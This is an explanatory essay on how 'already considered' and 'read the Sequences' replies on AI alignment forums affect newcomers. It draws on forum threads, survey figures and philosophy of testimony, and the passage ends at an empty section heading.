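# How "already considered" replies affect newcomers and the openness of AI alignment discussion

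## What an "already considered" reply is and where it is used

An "already considered" reply tells a newcomer that a forum has dealt with their point before, instead of answering it. Regular members often give such replies on public web forums about AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may become far more capable than the people overseeing them. Researchers at companies, universities and non-profits work on alignment, but much of the argument about it takes place on these forums, where a stranger can propose a solution or dispute a premise. The forums are old enough that many of these proposals resemble ones the regulars have argued over before.

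### The forums and the Sequences

The best-known wording of the reply, "read the Sequences", comes from LessWrong, a forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who had liked his essays on a group blog called Overcoming Bias. Those essays, known as the Sequences, run to over half a million words. According to LessWrong's guide for new users, there were originally about 700 of them. An edited version from 2015 keeps about 400, and a selection of 50 highlights serves as a starting point. Their main subject is how to form true beliefs and make good decisions, with long sections on evidence, language, quantum physics and ethics. AI comes up throughout, and Yudkowsky founded the site partly in the hope that people who reasoned better would think better about AI, so someone who asks about AI may be told to read essays about belief. In 2014 Yudkowsky estimated that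 60% of the content was standard positions, 25% was ideas that a reader could find elsewhere with some effort, and 15% was original.

In an informal poll from the site's early years, 21 people said when they had read the Sequences and none said they hadn't, but the pollster had added that option late and where voters could miss it. In his *2012 Survey Results*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who ran the site's yearly census, reported that 306 of 1,183 respondents, about a quarter, had read nearly all of the Sequences. Another 349 had read less than a quarter of them or none, and 99 of those had not known they existed. In 2024 the share who had read all or nearly all was 41%, but only 279 people took part and half of them had answered earlier surveys, so the figure probably describes committed members better than the site as a whole.

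The Alignment Forum is a members-only venue for technical work, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. According to the Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, about 50 to 100 members can post there directly, and LessWrong is the best place for everyone else to begin. In a LessWrong thread titled *the alignment forum should have more transparent membership*, an Alignment Forum administrator explained that staff accept almost no applications and prefer to choose new members themselves. Outsiders who object to something on the Alignment Forum will therefore usually do so on LessWrong.

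The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Many of them consider AI one of the most pressing problems, so the forum hosts a lot of AI safety debate. In the EA Forum's *new start here*, the moderators advise newcomers not to start by writing a post, and mention that they often move first posts off the front page for breaking its norms.

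All three sites use karma, a score for posts, comments and users based on readers' votes. On LessWrong, a vote from a user with a long record of upvotes can count for more than a beginner's vote.

### Three forms of the reply

Suppose a newcomer writes a post asking why people could not just switch a dangerous AI off. An unnamed "already considered" reply points to no particular text, a reading-list reply points to a whole body of writing, and a linked reply gives the specific text where somebody argues the point.

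| Form | A possible answer | What the newcomer can do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unnamed reply | "We've been over this many times." | Search the site, without knowing what name the earlier discussion gave to the problem |
| Reading-list reply | "Read the Sequences first, then come back." | Start on several hundred essays, few of which bear on the question |
| Linked reply | "An AI with a goal usually achieves less of it once it is off, so it has a reason to stop you. This essay works through the argument", with a link to the essay | Read one text and say where it fails |

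A newcomer who receives the linked reply may find that the essay does not cover their idea. For example, they may have been thinking of a technician cutting the power to a data centre at a breaker the AI cannot reach, while the essay is about what the AI would want and assumes that it could act on those wants. The other two forms give the newcomer no quick way to find this out.

A LessWrong commenter made the same distinction in a long 2012 thread prompted by a post calling for a stricter LessWrong. The commenter wrote that an instruction to read everything "merely dismisses the reader", whereas naming the sequence that contains the argument "provides useful material".

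A link to a single sequence falls in between. A sequence can contain dozens of essays, so the link is much narrower than "read the Sequences" but still much broader than a link to a page. One LessWrong user recalled asking a simple question about personal identity in the site's chat channel and being pointed to one of the Sequences. The user found this more helpful than an improvised argument would have been, but remained unpersuaded. That reply is closer to the linked form, since it directed the user to the argument.

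### Silence and downvotes

An "already considered" reply tells someone that the topic they raised is old. Newcomers who describe a cold reception often don't distinguish this reply from getting no other answers or seeing their score go down.

A downvote is much harder to interpret. LessWrong users are expected to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of, which covers tone, length and clarity as well as argument. Comments also have a separate vote for agreement, but posts do not, so someone whose first post is downvoted cannot tell from the score whether readers thought it false, stale or badly written. An older welcome page written by volunteers told newcomers that many downvotes on one topic often mean that several members think they are missing an important point. By that rule of thumb, a run of downvotes is close to an unnamed reply without the words.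 This reading is still a guess, and the page also said it was perfectly acceptable to ask for an explanation.

Readers may also make the same judgement without replying. In the 2012 post, the writer admitted to ignoring whole discussions that contradicted the Sequences, because informed criticism was hard to tell from familiar mistakes, and to missing "a lot of good stuff" as a result. A newcomer who gets no reply cannot tell whether people ignored the post for this reason or never opened it.

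### What the person replying may be claiming

Someone who writes "we've been over this" may mean that the point is not new, that it is wrong, or that the newcomer has not done the reading the forum expects. Often they mean all three. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

In the off-switch example, a single link can show that the question is not new, but showing that the proposal is wrong is harder. The usual answer is that an AI with a goal has a motive to resist shutdown. It would also need the means, and whether it has them depends on the system, not on how old the question is. The person replying also infers from the question that the asker has not done the reading, and this can be wrong. Someone who has read the standard essay and found it unconvincing might ask about the off switch in almost the same words as someone who has never heard of it. The 2012 post also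 conceded that it was "quite hard to tell the difference" between an intelligent critic who knew the arguments and someone making a familiar mistake for the millionth time.

Participants in that thread also disagreed about which of these claims the forum could justifiably make. The author had treated the Sequences as a body of knowledge and not merely of arguments, which comes close to saying that anyone who contradicts them is wrong. One commenter objected that they were "settled tropes" and far from settled science. Another thought this dispute was beside the point, because nobody expected newcomers to agree with the essays, only to know them well enough that the regulars didn't have to repeat the basics. A reader who studied a sequence and still disagreed would probably have something interesting to say and get upvotes for it. On that view, "read the Sequences" means only that the newcomer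 is unprepared, but the phrase doesn't make that clear, and a newcomer can easily take it to mean that their objection is wrong.

People disagree about what the required reading is. In a later EA Forum thread, one commenter held that the Sequences were still by far the best large thing to read for anyone starting on alignment. Another found none devoted to AI risk in the list of Sequences and recommended half a dozen newer reports and essays by people in the field. The two would disagree about whether someone who had read all of those but none of the Sequences was well prepared or a beginner.

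### Where and how often people give it

Some opening claims draw the "already considered" reply more than others. One commenter in 2012 did not mind people who had skipped the Sequences, as long as they did not repeat points that had "already been discussed to death". The commenter listed three common ones: an obvious solution to the whole problem of friendly AI (an older name for much of what people now call alignment), a theory that reduces all of morality to one thing, and the claim that LessWrong is a cult in need of a brave outsider. The post's author added the suggestion that an AI would surely know better than humans what is right.

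Sometimes newcomers ask for the reply. In LessWrong's guide, the moderators suggest that people with an idea ask in an open thread, "does LessWrong have anything on that already?" The best answer is an "already considered" reply with a link. Moderators can also give the reply by rejecting a submission. Since 2023, they may reject a first submission that overlooks existing arguments, which then appears only on a page of rejected content, without its author's username.

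The only evidence of how often these replies are used is testimony, nearly all of it from regulars and about the reading-list form. One commenter in the 2012 thread thought that "read the sequences" was becoming rare as a counterargument, having seen it once in the previous week or two, at a time when the site had an unusual number of contrarian newcomers. Another said that, as far as they knew, nobody was ever told to read all of the Sequences. But in the same thread, another participant had written that people interested in the site's kind of rationality should read and understand the Sequences, "yes, all of them", or go somewhere else. After many objections, this participant withdrew the demand and asked only that people make an effort. The remark was addressed to everyone rather than to a particular newcomer, so the two statements do not strictly conflict, but a newcomer reading the thread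 would still have seen the instruction.

Two other reports of a decline may well rest on one person's impression. A LessWrong post from the site's early years says that people used to tell newcomers who wrote poor comments to come back when they had read the Sequences, and that this practice had stopped. The post relies for this on the observation of one user, David Gerard. An article on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, translated "you should try reading the sequences" as an obscenity and then added that the habit seemed to have stopped once somebody drew attention to it. Gerard, by his own account, wrote large parts of that article. His impression may be accurate, since he followed the site closely, but it concerns one phrase in one period.

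Regulars may still meet the same objections after a phrase becomes less common. The EA Forum commenter who recommended the Sequences also complained that most of their conversations about alignment with people who had arrived in the previous five years consisted of summarising essays from the Sequences, which had become annoying. A short "already considered" reply saves regulars this repeated explaining.

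No later count seems to exist. LessWrong's *Surveys* page lists more than a hundred polls, censuses and analyses from 2009 to early 2026, and none of the titles suggests that anyone asked members how often they had given or received such a reply. These replies would also be hard to count. A search of old comments for "read the Sequences" would turn up friendly recommendations along with dismissals. It would miss the unnamed replies, which have no fixed wording, and anything said in chat channels or in person.

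The survey question closest to this subject was an open-ended one from 2024 about the worst thing about LessWrong. The organiser used a language model to summarise the answers, and the published summary included perceived insularity among the worries. It doesn't show how many respondents raised this worry, or whether any of them had "already considered" replies in mind.

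## How much the reply shows about the objection

When a regular says the forum has already dealt with a point, the newcomer gets no argument to assess, only the regular's word. Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony, and people could hardly manage without it. How much the newcomer should conclude from it depends on what the regular has vouched for and on how well regulars tell good objections from bad ones. No study seems to have measured how well they do this on alignment forums, so the answer has to come from reasoning and from a few disputes in which someone asked for the missing source.

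### Discussed or refuted

A forum regular can truthfully say that an objection has come up before whether members answered it well, answered it badly, lost interest in arguing about it, or never replied. Only a good answer gives anyone a reason to think the objection is wrong, and a newcomer can't tell whether there was one unless the regular identifies it. The regular may not know either, since they may have read the old argument years ago and remember only their impression of who won.

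In a dispute about Richard Dawkins's book *The God Delusion*, the biologist H. Allen Orr wrote that reviewers had "shredded" its central argument, which is that a God who designed living things would need explaining as much as they do. In his *Open Letter to H. Allen Orr* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked which published critique Orr endorsed. The reviews Dennett had seen "scoffed and hooted and clawed" at the argument, and he doubted that any of them had soundly rebutted it. Orr had also written that C. S. Lewis had disposed of another of Dawkins's claims, and Dennett asked whether Orr now endorsed Lewis's passage as an adequate rebuttal. A critic who endorses a specific rebuttal has to defend it, faults included, which a general claim that reviewers shredded the argument doesn't require.

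Dennett did much the same himself. In an earlier letter he said he had looked over large piles of recent religious thought and found almost all of it so dreadful that ignoring it was the kindest policy, and readers could not check that claim either.

A sound refutation may also answer a different objection from the one raised. On the EA Forum, a commenter who described themselves as one of the more senior safety researchers complained about a list of common reasons for doubting the case for AI risk. The list did not link to explanations of what was wrong with each reason, which the commenter thought made it closer to mockery. One entry was that the case is not empirically testable. The commenter split this into two points, one of which was that researchers do good work far more easily when they quickly find out whether their ideas are right. A good answer to the view that untestable claims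 are meaningless would not address this point about feedback, but a newcomer could notice that only if they could see the answer.

Answers also go out of date. The Sequences draw on psychology experiments about biases in human judgement, and a LessWrong commenter has acknowledged that some of this material now looks doubtful because many studies in the field turned out to be wrong. A newcomer who knows which experiment a reply relies on can check whether it has held up.

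### A hundred objections

Suppose newcomers post 100 objections on an alignment forum. Ninety are repeats that already have sound answers, five are repeats whose standard answers are weak, and five are new. The forum's experts dismiss all 95 repeats, along with 3 new objections that they mistake for old ones. About 92% of their dismissals are right (90 of 98), but they also dismiss 8 of the 10 objections that deserve a proper hearing.

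The experts would probably think they were doing well, because wrong dismissals look the same afterwards as correct ones. Whether or not the objection was new, or the standard answer to it was weak, the newcomer leaves or drops the point, and nobody goes back to check.

A newcomer who accepts the dismissal will also be right about 92% of the time, but mostly because 90% of the objections had sound answers to begin with. A newcomer who knew this and had received no reply would already have been 90% sure that their objection had a sound answer, so the dismissal adds less than two percentage points.

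A formula gives the same result. Let s be the share of objections that have a sound answer, and m the share of the remaining, worthwhile objections that the experts dismiss anyway. If the experts dismiss every objection that has a sound answer, the chance that a dismissed objection has one is s / (s + m(1 − s)). With s at 0.9 and m at 0.8, this is 0.9 / 0.98, or about 0.92.

| What changes in the invented example | Dismissals that are right | Worthwhile objections lost |
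| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 90 of 98 (92%) | 8 of 10 |
| Experts dismiss everything without reading it | 90 of 100 (90%) | 10 of 10 |
| Experts recognise all the new objections but still dismiss every repeat | 90 of 95 (95%) | 5 of 10 |
| Experts also recheck old answers and catch 4 of the 5 weak ones | 90 of 91 (99%) | 1 of 10 |
| Same habits as at first, but 990 of 1,000 objections have sound answers | 990 of 998 (99%) | 8 of 10 |
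| Same habits as at first, but only 50 of 100 objections have sound answers | 50 of 90 (56%) | 40 of 50 |

The accuracy of the dismissals depends mostly on the mix of objections. Experts who read nothing are still right in 90% of their dismissals, and experts who keep their careless habits reach 99% if nearly all newcomers are repeating earlier objections. The share of worthwhile objections lost depends on how closely the experts look, and it stays at 80% as long as their habits don't change. A long record of correct dismissals therefore shows very little about how many good objections the forum has missed.

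Five of the eight losses in the original example come from weak answers to old objections. Experts cannot prevent these losses by getting better at spotting new ideas. They have to reread the old answers and check whether they still work. The reply "we've discussed it" does the most damage in these five cases because it is true in all of them.

The table's last row also describes newcomers who have read the standard answer and still object, and who therefore aren't typical of the 100. If half of them have a worthwhile point, and the experts treat them like everybody else, there is only a 56% chance that an objection has a sound answer when an expert dismisses it. These newcomers should give a dismissal less weight than beginners do, but the expert often can't tell the two groups apart.

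Scott Alexander made a related argument on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022. He imagined a security guard who stops checking noises because every one he has checked was the wind. The guard is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it would be just as accurate. Alexander worried more about several experts who secretly rely on the same rule of thumb. A listener who is already 99.9% confident in a conclusion may become 99.999% confident after hearing them agree, even though the experts have given no new information.

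On a forum, five regulars who say "we've been over this" may therefore provide no more evidence than one. In the invented example, a second expert's dismissal would raise the newcomer's estimate from 92% to about 93% if the two experts judged each objection independently, but would have no effect if both dismissed anything that sounded familiar.

A LessWrong commenter objected that Alexander's story assumes the guard's job is to detect robbers. A guard can also deter them. Likewise, regulars who turn away repeated objections keep a thread on topic, which can be worth doing even when it gives the newcomer almost no information. But this is different from judging the objection, and a regular could do it without implying that the objection is wrong.

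### Deferring to an expert

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons when they learn an expert's view. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) describes epistemic authority as something people ascribe to others because of their favourable relation to goods such as true belief, knowledge or understanding. Linda Zagzebski holds that the authority's belief should replace the layperson's other reasons, not just add to them. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* argues that neither replacing nor adding is right as a general policy.

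Replacing one's own reasons with an expert's judgment makes sense when the expert has already weighed those reasons. If a doctor has examined a symptom and found nothing wrong, a patient who treats that symptom as a further reason to worry counts it twice. But if the patient forgot to mention the symptom, the doctor's verdict does not cover it.

A regular who says "we've considered that" is assuring the newcomer that someone has already examined the objection. This is true of the 90 repeats with sound answers, and the newcomer should probably let those go. But if a new objection merely resembles an old one, the assurance is false, and a newcomer who accepts it gives up a reason that nobody has weighed.

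### Warnings about what others will say

Sometimes people hear the reply before the objection. A respected member might write, in an introduction to alignment, that people will tell you we can simply switch an AI off, but that we dealt with this long ago. When readers then meet the off-switch argument, they already believe it fails. The philosopher Endre Begby named this move "evidential preemption" in his 2021 paper of that title. A speaker makes a claim and warns the hearer that they will later meet evidence that seems to contradict it, suggesting that this evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already taken it into account.

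Begby argued that the hearer may be rational to go along with this. A hearer with good reason to trust a speaker's claim has the same reason to trust the speaker's assessment of all the evidence that bears on it, including the evidence the speaker is warning about. He also argued from probability that evidence a hearer expects should change their mind less than evidence that surprises them. He called the exploitative use of such warnings "epistemic grooming", but thought they also had honest uses, such as guiding people with limited time through complicated evidence. An introduction to alignment could be exploitative or honest in this sense, depending on whether its author has a good answer to the off-switch argument.

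In *Against Evidential Preemption*, Butzer (2024) replied that the warning alone gives you no reason to discount what others say. Suppose a passer-by tells you that it is two o'clock but that others may say it is four. You should trust her less than if she had simply said two, since you have learnt that people disagree. Begby had anticipated such cases, and thought that warnings work best on contested subjects, where it is easy to see why others might be wrong.

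Butzer therefore moved on to a contested subject, the US Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. A passer-by's warning about opposing views should still carry no weight. A professor of constitutional law who gives the same warning may entitle you to discount much of what you later hear in a bar or on television. But if an equally eminent professor disagrees, you can't dismiss them just because the first one spoke earlier.

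On this account, your prior reason to rate the speaker above the people who disagree justifies discounting them, and it would do so even if nobody had warned you. Begby's best remaining case was one where you have good reason to trust Smith and know nothing about Jones. He thought Smith's warning then spares you from losing confidence when Jones disagrees. Butzer answered that you should already have lost a little confidence when Smith told you that Jones would disagree. This seems right, and it means that a forum reply like "We've been over this many times" gives a newcomer evidence for the objection as well as against it. The newcomer learns that many people have independently found the objection convincing, and that people who have heard it many times still reject it. Which should count for more depends on how much the newcomer already had reason to trust the regulars.

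Unlike Butzer's hearers, who have only other people's opinions to go on, the newcomer has an argument whose premises they can examine. An expert's assurance can make the newcomer suspect a mistake in the argument, but it does not show where the mistake is.

### The Courtier's Reply

Another debate concerns whether a critic needs to have done the reading at all. In December 2006 the biologist PZ Myers wrote a parody of reviewers who complained that Dawkins knew too little theology. In it, a courtier of the emperor with no clothes objects that Dawkins calls the emperor naked without having studied the learned treatises on the emperor's wardrobe. Dawkins quoted most of the parody in a later preface to *The God Delusion*. Its title, "The Courtier's Reply", became a name for any answer that tells critics to read more without showing how the reading would defeat their argument.

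The term "Courtier's reply" fits "read the Sequences" rather well, and LessWrong members have made the comparison themselves. One called the instruction "often a condescending Courtier's reply". Another answered that the instruction is a fallacy only when it hides the lack of a counterargument, because a short question can have a long answer that is easy to get wrong.

Whether Myers's joke is fair depends on what the unread books contain. Dangerous Idea's blog post *The Courtier's Reply* (2011) argues that the colour of the emperor's imaginary clothes is irrelevant because anyone can see he is naked, but that some arguments against religion may depend on what believers actually hold. A LessWrong commenter read the parody in a similar way, saying that the treatises on the emperor's clothes are beside the point because they assume he is wearing some, not because they are long.

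Other critics of Myers thought the reading was relevant. Edward Feser (2011), a philosopher who defends traditional theism, called the accusation the "Myers Shuffle", a rationalisation for refusing to find out what the other side says. The philosopher Eric Reitan argued in *A Case of Atheistic Fundamentalism?* (2009), on his blog The Piety That Lies Between, that theology offers an interpretation of human experience as a whole. He thought people can judge such interpretations only by comparing the best versions, so someone who refuses to read the best theology has protected their own view from criticism in advance.

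Reitan also described an exchange on Myers's blog in which a commenter argued that the parody did not answer one particular review of Dawkins. Myers replied that the commenter had not read *The God Delusion* and told them to "toddle off" or he would block them. This was itself a Courtier's Reply, because the commenter's point was about the review and did not require having read the book.

In *The Courtier's Reply as Post-Theistic Attitude, Not Fallacy* (2014), an atheist writing on Secular Frontier gave a more sympathetic account of why people invoke the Courtier's Reply. He asked believers to imagine that most of the world accepted a claim they found obviously absurd, and that scholars spent whole careers defending it. Their impatience would be understandable, though it would refute nothing. Regulars on an alignment forum who have heard the same proposal for years are impatient in much the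 same way, and newcomers can easily mistake that impatience for a judgment on the proposal's merits.

There is also a legitimate reply that sounds similar. In a passage reproduced in Secular Frontier's *Jerry Coyne on Atheists Criticizing Other Atheists*, Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky had founded, distinguished the Courtier's Reply from what he called the "Not My Theology" reply. In the latter, a person points out that the criticism is aimed at a view they do not hold. If a newcomer argues that AI is no danger because machines cannot hate people, a regular can fairly answer that the worry does not involve hatred. To do so, the regular has to explain what the worry does involve, which begins to answer the objection.

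### When an unnamed refutation is enough

Deferring to a refutation that nobody has named is sometimes reasonable. Butzer's law professor is a good model because the hearer had reason to trust the professor before any mention of opponents. A newcomer has similar grounds if the person replying has done well-regarded work on the question and clearly understood the objection, and if no equally qualified people disagree. Deferring also makes more sense for someone who thought of the objection that afternoon than for someone who has read the usual answer and can say what is wrong with it.

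Many common objections meet these conditions. Most researchers would agree that an AI could know what people want without wanting it too, so a beginner who hears that this point is well established can safely rely on it for now. Researchers disagree much more about how likely a capable AI would be to resist being shut down, so a beginner who hears a regular call that question settled is hearing one side of a disagreement.

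A newcomer can defer without concluding that the objection is false, by no longer pressing the point and assuming that an answer probably exists, while remaining ready to look at it. But they should not tell other people that the objection has been refuted. The next person would mistake this for a second expert opinion when it only repeats the first, which is how Alexander's false consensus builds up. A newcomer who is about to base a career or a research project on the answer has good reason to ask for the source first.

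### Critics who do not name their refutations

Critics of LessWrong have also appealed to refutations they did not name. In one LessWrong thread, a user asked what it would mean for the site if Cox's theorem were false. Under the theorem, roughly, any way of assigning degrees of belief that meets a few reasonable-looking requirements is equivalent to probability theory. LessWrong users often treat beliefs as probabilities, and Joseph Halpern had published a counterexample to the theorem. One commenter answered at length that the site would survive, since a repaired version of the theorem might hold and members would be excited to find an alternative if it didn't. A critic predicted that members would instead attack whoever pointed out the problem.

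When asked for evidence, the critic offered two downvotes and an old comment in which Yudkowsky had called an AI researcher an idiot. The critic then said that well-informed people had made good objections under many of the Sequences, that nobody had gone back to answer them, and that they were missing from the edited version. If this is true, those objections were discussed but never refuted.

The other commenter tested the claim by picking six of the essays at random, starting at a random place in the comments and reading until they found a substantial objection. Three essays had attracted little real disagreement. Under one, a reader had raised what seemed a reasonable counterpoint about religion and moral heroism, and hardly anyone had responded. The commenter judged that none of the objections threatened anything important. Six essays out of about 700 is a small sample, and the commenter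 was judging a dispute they were part of, but most such disputes get less checking than this.

The critic answered with a list of topics, including the site's versions of Bayesian reasoning and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours hypotheses a short computer program can express. The commenter complained that finding the refutations would mean going through "everything anyone has ever written about those ideas". Newcomers could make the same complaint about being told to "read the Sequences".

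The critic eventually supplied links. One led to an objection to the claim that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is simpler than its rivals by Solomonoff's standard. The objector had pointed out that people who make this claim never write out the programs whose lengths they are supposed to be comparing. The commenter thought this was reasonable and answered it, but admitted that the answer was "a bit hand-wavy" and could be wrong. Another link was supposed to show members calling somebody a troll for a related argument. The commenter found that people had disagreed politely with the argument, and that the remark about trolling came from a different discussion, about duplicate accounts the person had used to agree with their own comments.

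The commenter also gave examples of criticism that LessWrong had welcomed. One was a severe assessment of Yudkowsky's organisation by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. It had a score of +325, and the organisation's leaders had thanked him for it. The critic was not persuaded, writing that "the big people get treated right" and that this was compatible with "the little people being shot". Karnofsky was assessing the organisation as a possible recipient of donations, so the response to him is weak evidence of how the same members would treat an unknown newcomer.

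## Who bears the cost of finding the original argument

In the dispute about Cox's theorem, the critic said that good objections had gone unanswered, and the other commenter had to read through old comment threads to check. When a reply names no source, someone else has to look for it, or the argument goes unread. A regular who has read the argument before could usually find it fastest, but some regulars have explained at length why they don't want to do this. Nearly all the evidence about this burden is testimony from forum threads. Evidence on whether AI search tools can take over the searching comes from experiments in other fields.

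### Why regulars decline

A 2012 post called for a stricter LessWrong. Its author liked the site because people there could discuss unusual subjects without wading through beginners' mistakes, and credited this to the number of members who had read the Sequences. The author often noticed people making mistakes that one of those essays already answered. The obvious response was to tell them which essay to read, but, the author wrote, "that's actually not what I want to do with my time here".

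The post's main complaint was that corrections harmed everybody else. Each one took up space in a thread and attention that members could have given to unsolved problems. It had become easiest to skip any thread that contradicted the Sequences. Only the site's promoted posts seemed safe, and the rest was "a minefield". On this account, a beginner's mistake wastes much more than the minutes somebody spends answering it, and it also harms informed critics, whose comments go unread.

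At least one other member also skimmed threads for familiar names and read only their comments. Two people are too few to establish how common this was, but the mechanism is plausible, and it gives regulars a good reason to keep corrections short. They can still include the source, since a link takes up little room in a thread.

The author proposed no definite remedy, but admired the strict moderation of an older mailing list and wondered about separating the site's public face from its more exclusive discussion. In the comments, they added that people who hadn't done the reading were welcome if they avoided the topics it covered. One reply came from a lawyer who had read most of the core essays, though not in order, and who cared about reasoning well but not about AI. The lawyer said a higher standard would exclude people like them, and had already held back several posts for fear they weren't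 good enough. Stricter standards would therefore also discourage contributions from people who weren't making the mistakes.

Scott Alexander's *Against Interminable Arguments* (2016) opens with a scene from *Fiddler on the Roof* in which a peaceful village erupts whenever somebody mentions an old quarrel over whether an animal was a horse or a mule. Alexander's own community expected people to defend their beliefs with evidence. He thought this norm was good, but that it led members to see reopening such quarrels as a virtue and avoiding them as cowardice.

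For him, a discussion was productive if he took part because he wanted to, and interminable if he felt he had to. He might feel he had to because other readers seemed to believe a bad argument, because somebody had insulted his friends, or because opponents might turn his view into a laughing stock if he stayed silent. Someone arguing for these reasons is defending themselves, so they rarely concede anything and are more likely to be hostile. The other side then feels obliged to reply.

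Newcomers keep this cycle going, Alexander thought, because they don't know the arguments and aren't yet bored by them. They may also mistake a regular's refusal to engage "for the 9000th time" for a refusal to engage at all. A person who has just thought of a question about gender may find it fascinating, while the transgender person they ask may have had the same debate two thousand times. Alexander said he sometimes felt like the second person when somebody argued that a smart enough AI would realise that making paper clips is silly and choose compassion. He wanted to answer that somebody must have raised this point in fifty years of thinking about machine ethics, and that a web search would probably find the reply. He admitted this was the "read the Sequences" answer that so many people find annoying.

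He asked regulars to be more patient with newcomers, and newcomers to accept being sent to the archives. He also wanted communities to make clear that nobody has to defend a position every time someone asks. This is a strong argument against debate on demand, but a regular can decline to debate and still give a link. The best objection to linking is that the newcomer may read the text and come back with a rebuttal, starting the argument the link was supposed to prevent. One commenter under Alexander's post said they had read the recommended hundred-page article, still disagreed for the same reasons, and searched the web three times. They wanted a link to something that addressed their point.

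Another commenter thought reluctance to link was a bad sign. After this person wrote an introduction to high-frequency trading, informed people began referring newcomers to it. The commenter argued that linking to a text that proves your point is more satisfying than insisting that one exists, so if people in a field never link, they probably have nothing to link to. Someone else answered that regulars may suspect a trick, since trolls used to pose as beginners asking for simple explanations. Regulars may also remember the argument but be unable to find it.

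### What newcomers have to read

At 250 words a minute, half a million words take about 33 hours to read. The RationalWiki article mentioned earlier gave a higher total for the Sequences, around a million words, with 300,000 to 450,000 in the four "core" ones. The index pages for those four ran to more than 10,000 words, or about 40 minutes of reading before the first essay.

| Reading | Words | Hours at 250 words a minute |
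| --- | --- | --- |
| The four core sequences (RationalWiki's estimate) | 300,000 to 450,000 | 20 to 30 |
| Half a million words of the Sequences | 500,000 | 33 |
| All the Sequences (RationalWiki's estimate) | about 1,000,000 | 67 |

These figures assume that every essay reads like ordinary prose, which the ones on quantum physics and probability don't.

One newcomer who started the Sequences but stopped partway called them "not just long, it's deceptively long", because the index put whole groups of essays behind single links. Many titles were clever but uninformative, and the introductions seldom made clear who needed to read what. To follow discussions that mentioned Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating probabilities given evidence, the newcomer needed only one worked problem, the theorem's name and an explanation of how people on the site used the term. Getting these meant reading a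 very long introduction, which still left them unsure how the site used the term. They compared being told to finish the essays first to studying music theory without ever having heard music, since the discussions were what had made them curious.

A regular compared this attitude to dropping an introductory mechanics textbook for a popular science magazine. Another participant thought the comparison too generous to the essays, which they had found full of anecdotes and short on technical substance. The newcomer offered to help write a single introductory page with definitions and links. Members replied that proposals to improve the site usually led to long discussions and no work, and that the people who ran it were busy with other things. One suggested using the site's wiki, but noted that people who need an introduction are unlikely to write one. The members who could have written it already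 knew the essays, so they had the least need for it.

Summaries could also reduce how much newcomers have to read. In a different thread, one member argued that readers would dismiss the conclusions of the Sequences out of hand if they saw them without the supporting arguments, and challenged others to try presenting them that way. Another member reduced the main conclusions about AI to eight lines. A third reported getting better responses by summarising an essay in a few paragraphs, with no link, than by linking to it with a short explanation. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a newcomer with a single question could be given a few paragraphs, rather than only eight lines or 33 hours of reading.

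In 2023 a LessWrong moderator suggested about 20 hours of preparation for people whose first post on AI the site's staff had found too weak. They should read background material for about 16 hours, think for about four, preferably about one narrow question, and then write up the result. Sixteen hours is enough to read 240,000 words of ordinary prose, about half of the Sequences. The moderator agreed that this was a lot of work, and was content to lose people who seemed confused and would not put in the 20 hours. The moderator had some reading material in mind but had not yet compiled the list. The advice suits somebody who hopes to do alignment research, but 20 hours is a lot for somebody who only wants to know why people can't switch off a dangerous AI.

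Some newcomers try to avoid bothering regular members. In the *Open and Welcome Thread March 2023* (2023), one asked where to post naive questions about alignment, thinking that somebody had probably addressed them already but not knowing where to look. Another member linked to a thread for such questions, which had opened the day before. In LessWrong's autumn *Open Thread* (2023), another newcomer presented a method so simple that other people "must already have considered and discarded this approach", and asked about previous work on it. A reply saying only that the idea had already been considered would not have answered this newcomer, who had assumed as much and needed the source.

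### When finding a link saves time

Suppose a regular needs c minutes to find the right link. If they don't bother, some of the n people reading the exchange will look for the argument themselves. Call the share who do so q, and the minutes that a link would have saved each of them s. Without the link, readers lose n × q × s minutes between them. The regular's time may be worth more than theirs, so each of the regular's minutes counts as w reader minutes. Finding the link saves time overall when

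w × c < n × q × s.

With invented but reasonable numbers, the regular needs 5 minutes to find the link, ten people read the exchange, a fifth of them would search for the argument, and a link saves each searcher an hour. Without the link, readers lose 10 × 0.2 × 60 = 120 minutes in total, so it is worth finding unless a minute of the regular's time is worth more than 24 minutes of a reader's. That is hard to claim for most people who post on a forum, though someone might claim it for a leading researcher.

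The result depends heavily on how easily the regular can find the text and how many people are reading.

| Invented case | c | n | q | s | A link saves time if w is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic example | 5 | 10 | 0.2 | 60 | 24 |
| The regular must hunt for a half-remembered comment | 40 | 10 | 0.2 | 60 | 3 |
| Only the newcomer reads the reply | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 60 | 2.4 |
| A half-remembered comment and only one reader | 40 | 1 | 0.2 | 60 | 0.3 |

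In the last case, the regular should not search even if their time is worth no more than the newcomer's. They could still save the newcomer some trouble by admitting that they can't find the text.

Suppose the regular receives 30 requests like the basic one every week. Readers would save 60 hours a week and the regular would spend two and a half. The ratio has not changed, so the rule still favours linking, but because the rule adds everyone's minutes together, it doesn't show that one person spends the time while many others save it. A regular with three hours a week for the forum would have half an hour left for the discussions they came for. They might reasonably stop replying, or leave, and then nobody would get any links. In terms of the rule, w rises as the regular's free time runs out. The 2012 post made much the same complaint.

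If six regulars shared the work, each would need only 25 minutes. Keeping a list of links would also help. If the 30 requests concern ten different questions, and pasting a saved link takes half a minute, the weekly total falls from 150 minutes to 60. The commenter who wrote about high-frequency trading had reduced c almost to zero by writing one article. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* describes a similar resource for alignment, a question-and-answer site that Rob Miles started. It had 280 answers at the time, some of them responding to objections.

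The rule accounts only for time. It undervalues links because it leaves out the four-fifths of readers who don't search, some of whom may drop a good objection after a reply that names no source. It also overvalues links to texts that don't answer the question. If only half of links answer the question, the threshold in the basic example falls from 24 to 12.

### Whether AI search can find the argument

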